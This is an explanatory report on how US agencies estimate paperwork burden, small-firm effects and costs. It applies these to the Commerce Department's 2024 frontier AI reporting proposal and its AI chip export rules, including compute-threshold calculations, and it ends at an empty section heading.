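# Burden estimates and regulatory analysis in the US rules on frontier AI reporting and AI chip exports

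## The two rules and the analyses a US agency must write

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls and surveys the defense industrial base, the companies on which military supply depends. Between September 2024 and January 2025, it issued two rules on advanced artificial intelligence. One would have required developers of very large AI models and owners of very large computing clusters to report to BIS every quarter. The other put advanced AI chips, and the trained parameters of some models, under a worldwide licensing system. A federal agency normally has to write an analysis of how much paperwork a rule will create, whether it will hurt small firms and, for the costliest rules, what the country gains and loses. These analyses took up a little over one page for the reporting rule and less than one page of the 41-page chip rule.

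The reporting proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily journal, on September 11, 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had told the Commerce Department to collect the information, and BIS relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand records from industry. BIS wanted to know which companies were building or planning models with both military and civilian uses, how they tested and protected those models, and whether defense manufacturers could depend on the models. A proposed rule is not binding, and BIS never issued a final version. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025.

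The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the chip rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration. It was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public has commented. It aimed to keep the most capable models, and the chip clusters needed to train them, away from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, while still letting vetted buyers elsewhere get them. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the announcement was not a final action, and the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS formally rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026. The surviving parts include a license exception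 for chip manufacturing and the framework's worldwide reach over certain foreign-made chips, according to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A hypothetical rule illustrates an agency's ordinary duties. Suppose ten American companies make a precision laser useful in both factories and weapons, and together they export $600 million worth a year. An agency proposes that each company report on its buyers every quarter and get a license before any sale abroad.

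### Notice and comment

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic sequence. The agency publishes a proposal, accepts written comments from anyone, considers them, and publishes a final rule with a statement of its reasons. The rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later.

The notice for the laser rule would contain the draft text, its legal authority and the agency's questions, such as whether four reports a year are too many. BIS did much the same with the reporting proposal, allowing 30 days for comment and asking in particular about the quarterly schedule, the safe storage of the information companies submitted, and how much computing power should trigger the duty to report.

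The procedure works well for finding out what the agency has missed. A laser maker might point out that it sells mostly through distributors and does not know its final buyers, so nobody could fill in the form as drafted. The procedure is much less reliable for establishing how large an effect is, because commenters select themselves. The companies with the most to lose have both the sales data and a reason to estimate high, while the people a security rule spares from harm cannot comment because they will never know that it spared them. The number of comments is also a poor guide to a rule's importance. The diffusion framework applied to every country, yet by mid-May 2025 its docket at the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) showed 67 comments.

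### White House review

Executive Order 12866, *Regulatory Planning and Review*, has since September 1993 required agencies to send their more important rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) before publication. OIRA, part of the White House budget office, circulates the draft to other departments, asks questions and can send the rule back to the agency.

The order defines two categories of rule, one inside the other. A "significant regulatory action" is any rule that must go through this review. A rule can qualify because it is expensive, conflicts with another agency's work, changes the budget of a grant or benefit program, or raises a new legal or policy question. The agency must then send OIRA the draft, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of costs and benefits, which may be brief. The narrower category, defined in section 3(f)(1), covers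 the costliest rules, which officials long called "economically significant". Only these rules require a full regulatory impact analysis, in which the agency quantifies effects where feasible and compares the chosen rule with realistic alternatives. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Economically significant rules* counts 222 such rules in the regulatory pipeline across the whole government in Biden's final year.

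The dollar threshold for the costliest class of rules has changed twice. It was $100 million in annual effect on the economy until April 6, 2023, when Biden's Executive Order 14094 raised it to $200 million. Richard Revesz, then the head of OIRA, explained the change to ExecutiveGov (2023) as a way to focus OIRA and the agencies where their effort did the most good. Trump revoked Executive Order 14094 on January 20, 2025, the same day he revoked the order behind the reporting proposal. Going by the dates that George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center gives for these changes, the threshold was $200 million both when BIS published the reporting proposal in September 2024 and when it published the diffusion framework in January 2025. It is now $100 million again, the figure in OIRA's July list, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026).

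If the licensing requirement cost the laser makers a fifth of their exports, or $120 million a year, the dollar test alone would not have required the agency to write an impact analysis in September 2024 or January 2025, but would require one today. The definition also covers rules that "adversely affect in a material way" a sector of the economy, competition or jobs. That part has no dollar threshold, and a rule that cut an industry's exports by a fifth could reasonably be said to meet it. The classification therefore depends heavily on OIRA's judgment. BIS reported both of its AI rules as "significant", the wider label, and did not mention the costliest class.

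This kind of review determines whether a rule deserves scrutiny from the center of government and whether other departments object to it. Neither the label "significant" nor OIRA's clearance indicates how much a rule will cost. A cheap rule on a novel question can receive the label as easily as an expensive one.

The "significant" label has had a further consequence since the two AI rules came out. Executive Order 14192 (Federal Register, 2025), published in February 2025, requires agencies to offset new regulations by removing old ones. Under the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), a final rule generally counts as new if it is significant and its total costs are above zero. Executive Order 14215, from the same month, extended OIRA review to independent regulatory agencies. Under the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive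 Order 14215* (2025), those agencies must submit their rules at every stage so that OIRA can decide which are significant. The second order changed nothing for BIS, which was already subject to review as part of a cabinet department.

### The method of Circular A-4

Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's manual for regulatory impact analysis. The analyst starts with the problem the rule is meant to solve and describes a baseline, the world as it would develop without the rule. The analyst then estimates the costs and benefits of the rule and its main alternatives relative to that baseline, expresses them in dollars where possible, discounts future ones, and reports how uncertain the results are.

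In the laser case, the analyst would first estimate the loss from the exports that no longer happen. This loss is less than the $120 million in sales, because a company that does not build a laser also does not buy the parts or pay for the labor, and those resources can go to other work. If the companies would have made $30 million in profit on those sales, $30 million is closer to the real loss. The analyst would then add the cost of the paperwork and of delays to the sales that do go through. The analyst would also compare other designs, perhaps licenses for only a few destinations, or quarterly reports with no licensing.

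Benefits are harder. The agency wants to stop lasers from reaching a hostile weapons program, and it has no record of how often that would happen. Circular A-4 offers a break-even analysis for such cases, a calculation of how much harm the rule would have to prevent for its benefits to equal its known costs. If one diversion would do $1.5 billion of damage, and the rule costs $30 million a year, the rule pays for itself when it lowers the yearly chance of a diversion by

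$$\frac{30\ \text{million}}{1{,}500\ \text{million}} = 0.02,$$

or two percentage points. A reader can then ask whether two points is believable. The arithmetic cannot answer that, and the $1.5 billion is itself a guess, but the disagreement now has a definite object.

The budget office replaced the 2003 version of the circular in November 2023. The new version applied to proposed and interim final rules that reached OIRA on or after March 1, 2024, so it was in force when both AI rules came out. Executive Order 14192 then required the office to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 version.

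The choice between the two versions of the circular matters for a security rule. The 2003 circular has agencies discount future effects at 3 and at 7 percent a year, while the 2023 circular set a basic rate of 2 percent. Averting a $10 million harm ten years from now is worth about $8.2 million today at 2 percent, $7.4 million at 3 percent and $5.1 million at 7 percent. A rule with immediate costs and later benefits therefore looks better under the 2023 circular. The 2023 circular also gave agencies more room to count effects on people outside the United States, which the 2003 circular largely has them report separately. This affects the analysis of export controls, because they fall heavily on foreign buyers.

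### Burden hours and control numbers

The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 is narrower and covers the government's demands for information. An agency needs OIRA's approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more people, and the approval comes with a control number. If the collection doesn't display a valid number, the government cannot punish anyone for failing to answer. The implementing regulations presume that any rule of general application meets the ten-person threshold, so the questions in such a rule would need approval even if only nine companies had to answer them.

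To get the number, the agency explains why it needs the information and estimates the burden hours, the time that people outside the government will spend supplying it. It multiplies the respondents by the responses each files per year and the hours each response takes. If a quarterly laser report takes 25 hours, ten companies filing four each will spend 1,000 hours a year. If they also file a total of 300 license applications that take half an hour each, they will spend another 150 hours. At $100 an hour, the 1,150 hours come to $115,000.

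Knowing this is useful because it gives officials a reason to drop unnecessary questions and to look for answers another office already holds. But burden hours measure only the time spent on forms. In the example, the paperwork costs $115,000, and the estimate leaves out the $30 million in lost profit, which is roughly 260 times as much. The half hour per application stays the same whether the agency grants every license the next morning, takes eight months over each, or refuses them all. Nor does it change if a customer gives up and buys from a Japanese supplier, or if a weapons program never gets its laser. A small estimate is therefore no evidence that a rule is cheap, and a large one is no evidence that it does more harm than good.

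Regulatory analysts count dollar costs and savings separately from paperwork hours. *2025 the year in regulation*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, puts the net savings from that year's final rules at nearly $130 billion and the reduction in paperwork at nearly 60 million hours a year. The best-known number from the reporting proposal, 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, is a count of paperwork hours.

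### Small firms

Under the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980, an agency whose rule goes through notice and comment must also analyze the rule's effects on small businesses, small nonprofits and small local governments, and consider less burdensome alternatives for them. It can avoid the analysis by issuing a small-entity certification, a statement that the rule will not have a significant impact on a substantial number of such entities. The Small Business Administration sets the size limits for small businesses in each industry. For its reporting proposal, BIS cited maximums of $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees, with lower limits in some industries.

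Suppose two of the ten laser makers are small, each with $5 million in revenue, $4 million of it from exports. Quarterly reports would take each company 100 hours a year and cost it $10,000, or 0.2 percent of revenue, which it could bear. Losing a fifth of its exports would reduce its sales by $800,000, or 16 percent of revenue, which might be more than it could bear. The agency would include both figures in its analysis and consider alternatives, such as a single yearly report for small companies or an exemption for small orders. It might instead certify the rule on the ground that two companies are not a "substantial number", a phrase the Act does not define.

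The small-entity analysis concerns who bears a burden, so a rule that is ruinous to large companies can pass it. It also leaves out some small companies, because courts have read the Act to cover only entities that a rule regulates directly. A small machine shop, at home or abroad, that can no longer get its laser on time is therefore not counted. BIS certified the reporting proposal on the ground that only well-resourced technology companies would have anything to report. It did not have to certify the diffusion framework, because the duty to analyze small firms applies only when an agency must publish a proposal and take comments, and the export control statute had excused BIS from doing so.

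## How national security rules were excused from parts of that review, 1946 to 2023

Four provisions exempt national security rules from some of these duties. Three are in statutes from 1946, 1950 and 2018, and the fourth is in Executive Order 12866 of 1993. They overlap, but each lifts a different set of duties. BIS must therefore still seek public comment on rules it issues under the Defense Production Act, but it need not do so for export control rules. It must still send an export control rule on commercial goods to OIRA if the rule is significant.

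### The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946

The oldest exemption is at the start of the section of the U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure Act* that requires notice and comment. The section does not apply to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". An agency can issue a rule that qualifies without publishing a proposal, taking comments or waiting 30 days for it to take effect. On its face, the wording does not require the agency to show that the matter is urgent or secret.

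The phrase "to the extent" limits the exemption to the military or diplomatic part of a rule, which may not be the whole document. Suppose the agency in the laser example issued one rule that barred sales to a hostile weapons program and changed the labels on lasers for the home market. It could claim the exemption much more easily for the ban than for the labels. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the military half of the exemption in *Independent Guard Association of Nevada v. O'Leary*, where a guards' union challenged a Department of Energy rule with a provision on hallucinogens. The judges observed that the statute never defines "military function" but that its language implies "measurable contours".

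In Recommendation 73-5, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, proposed limiting the exemption largely to matters that an executive order requires the government to keep secret. It also urged agencies to take comments voluntarily in the meantime. Congress has not changed the exemption.

### The Defense Production Act, 1950 and 1992

Section 709 of the Defense Production Act governs rules under that statute, including those for BIS's surveys of industry. The 1950 version exempted such rules from almost all of the Administrative Procedure Act and required consultation instead. Each rule had to come with a statement that officials had consulted industry representatives, including trade associations, and considered their recommendations, or that special circumstances had prevented this. The requirement had little force, since a rule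 stayed valid even if a court later found the statement inaccurate.

Congress rewrote the section in October 1992. The current text, *Public participation in rulemaking* in the U.S. Code, still exempts these rules from the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking sections but imposes its own comment requirement. The agency must publish the regulation in the Federal Register, allow at least 30 days for comment, consider every comment received in that time, and publish written responses with the final rule. Thirty days is half the period that Executive Order 12866 recommends in most cases, but the duty to answer comments in writing is more explicit than the ordinary duty to state reasons.

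An agency can skip the advance comment period only for a temporary rule. The responsible official must find that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make the usual steps impracticable, publish that finding with brief reasons, and still take comments for at least 30 days before any regulation becomes final. Challengers can still go to court, because section 709 exempts rules from sections 551 to 559 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, and the provisions on judicial review are in sections 701 to 706.

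BIS has followed this route even when a proposal drew almost no comment. In June 2010, it proposed changes to its priorities and allocations regulations, under which the government can put defense orders ahead of a company's other work. It received one comment and, after considering it and deliberating internally, issued a second proposal. The final version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), came out more than four years after the first proposal.

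### Executive Order 12866 and its exception for exports

The exemption from White House review is separate from the exemptions in the statutes, and its wording differs in one important respect. Section 3(d)(2) of *Executive Order #12866* excludes from its definition of "regulation" any rule that pertains to "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States", the phrase Congress had used in 1946. The order defines a "regulatory action" as a step toward a regulation, and a "significant regulatory action" as a regulatory action with certain effects. An excluded rule therefore cannot be significant, however much it costs, and the agency does not have to send OIRA the draft or an assessment of costs and benefits.

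But section 3(d)(2) keeps two groups of rules under review, procurement regulations and "regulations involving the import or export of non-defense articles and services". A rule on exports of commercial goods is therefore subject to OIRA review even when its whole purpose is military or diplomatic. The statutory exemptions from notice and comment have no such exception.

The order does not define "non-defense articles", but the term most likely draws on the Arms Export Control Act (text reproduced by the research group TRAC). The Act requires a license, administered by the State Department, to export "defense articles" and "defense services" that the President has designated. BIS mostly regulates commercial goods and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. These include AI chips. On this reading, the laser in the earlier example is a non-defense article unless the President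 has designated it, even though it can be built into a weapon. The boundary is less clear for a few items on BIS's list, because in the 2010s the government moved military goods called the "600 series" from the State Department's control to BIS's. Advanced AI chips are not in that group.

A survey under the Defense Production Act is neither a procurement rule nor an export rule, so the export exception does not apply to it. BIS could argue that a survey of weapons suppliers pertains to a military function and is therefore entirely exempt from OIRA review. It did not make that argument for the 2024 reporting proposal, which it labeled significant.

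OIRA's administrator may also waive review of a particular rule or exempt further categories of rules. In an emergency, an agency need only notify OIRA as soon as possible and follow the usual steps as far as practicable. In 2017, President Trump ordered agencies to remove two rules for each new one. The law firm Venable (2017) reported that OIRA's guidance excused rules needed for national security from this requirement and gave BIS's export controls as an example. This guidance did not change OIRA's review of those rules.

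### The Export Control Reform Act of 2018

Long before 2018, the Export Administration Act of 1979 excluded export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. Congress also stated its intent that, to the extent practicable, agencies issue new controls "in proposed form with meaningful opportunity for public comment before taking effect" (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*).

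The Export Control Reform Act replaced most of the 1979 statute. Section 1762 of the new act, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Administrative procedure*, keeps the exemption but omits the statement about comments. With two narrow exceptions, it exempts everything the government does under the act's export control provisions from sections 551, 553 to 559, and 701 to 706 of title 5.

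Section 1762 is broader than the 1946 exemption in two ways. BIS does not have to argue that a particular rule involves foreign affairs, because the section covers every rule under those provisions. The section also excludes judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company cannot use the Act to ask a court to set aside an export control as arbitrary. Section 1762 does require the President to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before any amendment to the export regulations, with an explanation of its intent and rationale, but it sets no minimum notice period.

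### The duties that survive

The Regulatory Flexibility Act, which requires the small-business analysis, begins at section 601 of title 5 and is not on section 1762's list, but it still does not apply to export controls because of how it defines a rule. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* limits the term to a rule for which the agency publishes a general notice of proposed rulemaking under section 553(b) "or any other law". An export control needs no such notice, so BIS has no duty to analyze its effect on small firms. A rule under the Defense Production Act requires both the notice and the analysis, because section 709 is another law that requires a notice. The Paperwork Reduction Act and Executive Order 12866 do not depend on a notice of proposed rulemaking, so both still apply to export controls.

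| Duty | Defense Production Act survey rule | Export control rule on commercial goods |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a proposal and take comments first | Yes, for at least 30 days, unless the rule is temporary and urgent | No |
| Respond to comments in writing | Yes | No |
| Wait 30 days before the rule takes effect | No | No |
| Analyze effects on small firms, or certify that they are minor | Yes | No |
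| Send a significant rule to OIRA with an assessment of costs and benefits | Yes, unless the rule pertains to a military function | Yes |
| Write a full regulatory impact analysis | Only for the costliest class of rules | Only for the costliest class of rules |
| Get OIRA's approval for paperwork and estimate burden hours | Yes | Yes |
| Notify two committees of Congress in advance | No | Yes |
| Answer a challenge in court under the Administrative Procedure Act | Yes | No |

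The pattern can subject a rule's smaller cost to public comment and small-firm analysis while exempting the larger one. Suppose the agency splits its laser rule in two and requires the quarterly reports under the Defense Production Act and the licenses under the Export Control Reform Act. For each of the two small laser makers, the reports cost $10,000 a year, and the licensing requirement takes away $800,000 in sales. The agency must take comments on the reports and either analyze or certify their effect on the small firms, but neither requirement applies to the licenses.

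### The chip rule of October 2022

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and the equipment to make them. The first parts took effect on October 7, six days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register, and the last on October 21. The Export Control Reform Act has one route that includes notice and comment, section 1758. BIS said it did not use that route for the chipmaking equipment because of the urgent need to counter China's actions.

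The rule ends with five short numbered paragraphs on rulemaking requirements. BIS said that notice and comment were not required, citing section 1762 and, as an independent ground, the 1946 exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. It concluded that, without that requirement, it owed no small-business analysis, and it prepared none. Both conclusions follow from the statutes.

The paragraph on White House review is harder to defend. BIS stated that the rule was not a "significant regulatory action" because it pertained to a military or foreign affairs function under section 3(d)(2). It did not mention that section's exception for exports of non-defense articles, although the rule was largely about exports of commercial chips and equipment. BIS might have argued that a chip is no longer a "non-defense" article when it could end up in a Chinese weapons program, or that the parts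 of the rule on Americans' support for Chinese chip plants went beyond exports, but it made neither argument. Nobody outside the government could have challenged BIS's use of the exemption in court, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States.

The label "significant" on the rule's online record (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) is not evidence of how OIRA treated the rule in 2022. The label comes from a 2025 edition of the government's regulatory agenda, under a rulemaking number that the 2022 and 2023 chip rules share.

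For the paperwork, BIS estimated that companies would submit 1,700 more license applications a year. It gave the components earlier in the rule:

- 1,600 for advanced chips, computers and related technology
- 50 for chipmaking equipment
- 25 for goods going to certain Chinese chip plants and equipment makers
- 5 for supercomputer uses
- 5 for Americans' support of Chinese chip production

These add up to 1,685, which BIS evidently rounded to 1,700. At the agency's standard estimate of 29.4 minutes each, that many applications take about 833 hours a year, less than half the working time of one full-time employee. BIS did not publish that total. It wrote that the extra burden fit within the estimates for its existing control numbers, so the 2022 rule added nothing to the official count of burden hours.

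BIS planned to review most of the chip applications under a presumption of denial, so companies would spend most of the 833 hours on applications that were likely to be rejected. BIS acknowledged that the rule might disrupt companies' supply chains but did not estimate the cost in dollars. To limit the disruption, it issued a temporary license, valid until April 7, 2023, for some assembly and testing work in China on goods for customers elsewhere.

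### The chip rules of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered the comments on the 2022 rule a year later, when it published two more interim final rules. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the chip controls and extended the license requirement beyond China and Macau to other countries that posed national security or missile concerns or were under a US arms embargo. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) covered chipmaking equipment.

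BIS counted 43 relevant comments on 78 topics. They arrived too late to change the 2022 rule before it took effect, but they led to later corrections. Commenters had complained that it was unclear what counted as an "operation" in the rule's measure of chip speed. BIS replaced that measure with total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's operations per second in trillions times the bit length of each operation. Another commenter noticed that the 2022 rule required a license for certain computer technology for every country except Canada. BIS agreed this was unintended and removed the requirement. If BIS had published a proposed rule first, the public could have caught the mistake before it became law.

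Several commenters asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to consult industry before acting, and its replies contain much of the usual case for the exemptions, which rests on speed, secrecy and diplomacy. Speed matters because a proposed rule warns its target. BIS wrote that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It added that its earlier proposed rules were less urgent because they mostly covered goods already under State Department control. Secrecy matters when the reasons for a rule come from intelligence that the government cannot publish. Diplomacy matters because other countries make similar goods, and a government may have to act before its allies have agreed. In the equipment rule, BIS said it imposed controls before the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate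 their export controls, had adopted them because the need was urgent. *Military and Foreign Affairs Function Rule-Making Under the APA*, a law review article on the 1946 exemption, treats the matter as a balance between public participation and efficient government. Whether these reasons also excuse the lack of a cost estimate is disputed.

BIS's position on White House review changed without explanation. The 2023 chip rule makes no claim under section 3(d)(2) and states that it "has been designated" significant, the result the export exception suggests. OIRA's review was short compared with the 90 days the executive order allows. OIRA received the chip rule on October 10, 2023, according to a Reuters story carried by Greek City Times, and Chemical Facility Security News (2023), a blog that follows OIRA's announcements, reported its approval about a week later. OIRA approved the equipment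 rule on October 13, according to the blog's *OMB Approves BIS Interim Final Rule on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), and that rule had not appeared in the spring edition of the public agenda of planned regulations.

A week is not much time to examine a worldwide supply chain, but the Reuters story explained that the White House budget office posts export control rules only after several departments, including State, Defense and Commerce, have agreed on them. Much of the argument inside the government was therefore over before OIRA's review began. OIRA recorded both approvals as "consistent with change", meaning that the agency altered the draft during review, but neither that label nor the departments' earlier agreement shows how closely anyone looked at costs.

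After publishing a rule, the agency must also make public the assessment of costs and benefits that it gave OIRA. The 2023 chip rule contains the general instruction to assess costs and benefits, followed by a statement that the rule is significant and a discussion of paperwork. The published rule contains no assessment, though BIS may have given OIRA one separately.

The paperwork estimate is more detailed than the one from 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had created a license exception that gave companies standing permission to export certain chips without an individual license. Companies had to notify BIS before using the exception for sales to China. BIS expected 3,000 notifications a year and 950 additional burden hours, or 19 minutes per notification. The notifications use the same form as license applications, for which the rule lists 29.4 minutes. At that rate, they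 would take 1,470 hours. BIS did not explain the difference.

BIS also expected 200 more license applications a year but added no hours for them. It said that its 2022 estimate of 1,700 was higher than the number it received in the first year, so the hours already allowed could cover the new ones. BIS did not publish the actual number. This is one of the few cases in which BIS compared a forecast with what happened. The overestimate does not show that the 2022 rule cost less than expected. Companies may have applied less often because fewer sales needed a license, in which case the lost sales would be small. They may also have seen no point in applying under a presumption of denial, in which case the lost sales could be large.

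The estimate also covers only a narrow part of compliance work. One commenter said the 2022 rule affected tens of millions of components, programs and other items, each of which a company would have to mark, analyze or otherwise handle. BIS replied that it had made the controls more focused, which should reduce the burden where possible, but it gave no figure of its own. It also expected no change in burden from a new requirement to print the control classification of certain chips and computers on commercial invoices.

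The Export Control Reform Act sets a broader economic standard. Under section 1752, US policy is to use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy. A commenter quoted this passage and the requirement that BIS report to Congress every year on how its controls affect the country's scientific and technological leadership, and asked BIS to seek formal input from industry. BIS agreed that public input might help with the annual report and said it intended to invite comments in the next cycle. It did not describe how it had considered the economic impact of the chip rules.

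## The 2024 reporting proposal and the number of firms it would reach

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, the same month BIS revised its chip controls. Section 4.2 of the order (reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information on the largest AI systems. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to, had to describe how they trained, protected and tested them. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

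The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent users from using those abilities.

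The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand records for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. In the Federal Register notice, BIS argued that defense manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software, and that they would need the larger models to keep up with foreign competitors. BIS said the government therefore had to know how many companies could supply such models and whether it should encourage more. This reasoning fits questions about supply and reliability better than questions about the harm a model might do, such as whether it could copy itself or help someone build a biological weapon. BIS tied those questions to defense by saying that the government had to prepare the industrial base for hostile uses of the models.

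On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The September 2024 proposal would have made this one-time survey an ongoing reporting requirement, though companies that had answered in full would have had to report only additions and changes. BIS did not say in the proposal how many companies had received the survey or what their answers implied about the reach of the new rule.

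### The two thresholds

The order set thresholds that applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own. BIS kept the two main numbers and changed several of the conditions attached to them.

| | Executive Order 14110 (interim) | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
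| Cluster's theoretical peak speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Network linking the machines | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of the machines | A single data center | No limit |

Crossing either threshold would have triggered the duty. The proposal narrowed the cluster test by requiring faster links, and widened it by dropping the single-data-center condition, which brought in clusters spread across several buildings. Machines only had to be connected "transitively", so if machine A had a fast link to B, and B had one to C, all three belonged to the same cluster.

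To convert the cluster threshold into chips, take Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models when BIS wrote the proposal. It performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure leaves out sparsity, a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero and doubles the advertised speed. The threshold therefore corresponds to

$$\frac{10^{20}}{9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 101{,}000\ \text{chips}.$$

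The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so about 50,500 chips would reach the reporting threshold at 8-bit precision. The proposal does not specify a precision. It refers only to "integer or floating-point operations" for AI training, and developers have trained models at both precisions. A company with 70,000 H100s could therefore have concluded either that it had to report or that it did not.

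BIS had already dealt with this problem in its export controls, which use total processing performance. That metric accounts for bit length, so an H100 scores about 15,800 at either precision. BIS could have written the cluster threshold in the same units.

The number of chips needed to reach the thresholds also falls as chips improve. *AI data centers updates*, a changelog from the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, equates the 53,100 Nvidia B300 chips at Meta's Los Lunas site with 134,000 H100s. At that rate, about 40,000 B300s would reach the 16-bit threshold and about 20,000 would reach the 8-bit one.

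A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical peak, would complete a 10^26-operation training run in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Real training runs might achieve 30 to 50 percent of the peak and so take between 23 and 39 days. A cluster one-third the size could do the same work in two to four months. A developer could therefore cross the model threshold without having a reportable cluster, and a cloud company that trains no models of its own could own one.

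Parts of the proposal left room for dispute about who had to report. The training trigger applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, so it would have covered a large model with a narrow scientific purpose, even though BIS's questions were about dual-use foundation models. BIS defined training to include later fine-tuning but did not say whether a developer had to add together the operations used in the initial run and in fine-tuning. The cluster trigger covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, whereas the order covered anyone who possessed one, so a company that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect could have argued that it had nothing to report. It was unclear whether a company that rented a cluster came into possession of it.

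### The quarterly cycle

The duty applied to "covered U.S. persons", which included US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organization formed under US law, along with its foreign branches. Universities and nonprofit research centers counted as companies.

A covered person would email BIS on April 15, July 15, October 15 or January 15, listing any reportable activity under way or planned for the next six months. A large training run planned for September, for example, would go in the April notice. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer all of them. Each time BIS found a submission incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company would have seven days but could ask for an extension.

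The questions had to cover at least these four topics:

- current and planned training of dual-use foundation models, including how the company protects the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owns and holds the models' weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, and how the company protects them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did in response
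- other information on safety and reliability, or on risks to national security

BIS did not publish the questions themselves, and it could add topics.

One round of questions could take most of a quarter. Suppose a company sends its notice on April 15 and BIS replies with questions a week later. The company's answers are due on May 22. If BIS reports an omission on May 29, the corrected version is due on June 12. If BIS asks for clarification on June 19, the company must reply by June 26, less than three weeks before its next notice. The proposal set no deadline for BIS to send its questions, so rounds could also overlap.

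A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this by email in each of the next seven quarters. A single training run would therefore have required its developer to send at least eight quarterly emails over almost two years, most of which would have taken a few minutes. Most of the work would have been in answering BIS's questions. The amount of work depended on what those questions were, and nobody outside BIS had seen them.

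### The estimate of zero to 15 companies

BIS wrote in the proposal that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds at the time of publication, but gave no source or method for the range. It cited an April 2024 Epoch AI post only to support the statement that the lower limit for reporting exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

The post, *Tracking large-scale AI models*, would have been a poor source for a count of companies because Rahman, Owen and You (2024) counted only models. They found 81 trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the reporting threshold, and another 86 that might have been. They wrote that it would be useful to determine how many organizations could build such models, but that this was beyond the scope of their work. They did not count computing clusters either. They also projected that the top models would pass the threshold, 10^26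 operations, before the end of 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. BIS cited the post for how high the threshold was at the time but did not mention this projection.

The January survey should have given BIS better evidence, because developers were legally required to answer it. BIS may have published such a wide range for confidentiality, since the Defense Production Act restricts disclosure of what companies submit. But a narrower range would hardly have identified any company. BIS cannot have expected the number to stay at zero, because it also estimated that new respondents would spend 5,000 hours a year complying with the rule.

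Public evidence suggests that the low end of the range was about right for companies that had already crossed a threshold. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, written while California's legislature was considering an AI bill with the same threshold, listed no model believed to exceed 10^26 operations. The largest AI data center of September 2024 in a separate Epoch AI dataset was Colossus 1 in Memphis, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents on September 2, nine days before BIS published the proposal. A cluster of exactly 100,000 H100s falls about 1 percent short of the threshold for clusters at 16-bit precision but reaches almost twice the threshold at 8-bit. Google also had a site of about 80,000 H100-equivalents, which meets the threshold only at 8-bit. The number of companies with a reportable cluster was thus zero or two, depending on the precision used, which BIS had not specified.

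But the reporting duty was wider than the estimate because it also covered plans for the next six months. Elon Musk's xAI, the owner of Colossus 1, released Grok-3 in February 2025, five months after the proposal. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok-3 was the first model in its dataset to pass 10^26 operations. If the rule had been in force in September 2024, xAI would have had a training run to report when no finished model was yet above the threshold. BIS's own survey could have supplied a count of companies planning to cross either threshold, which would have described the rule's reach better.

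### The small-entity certification

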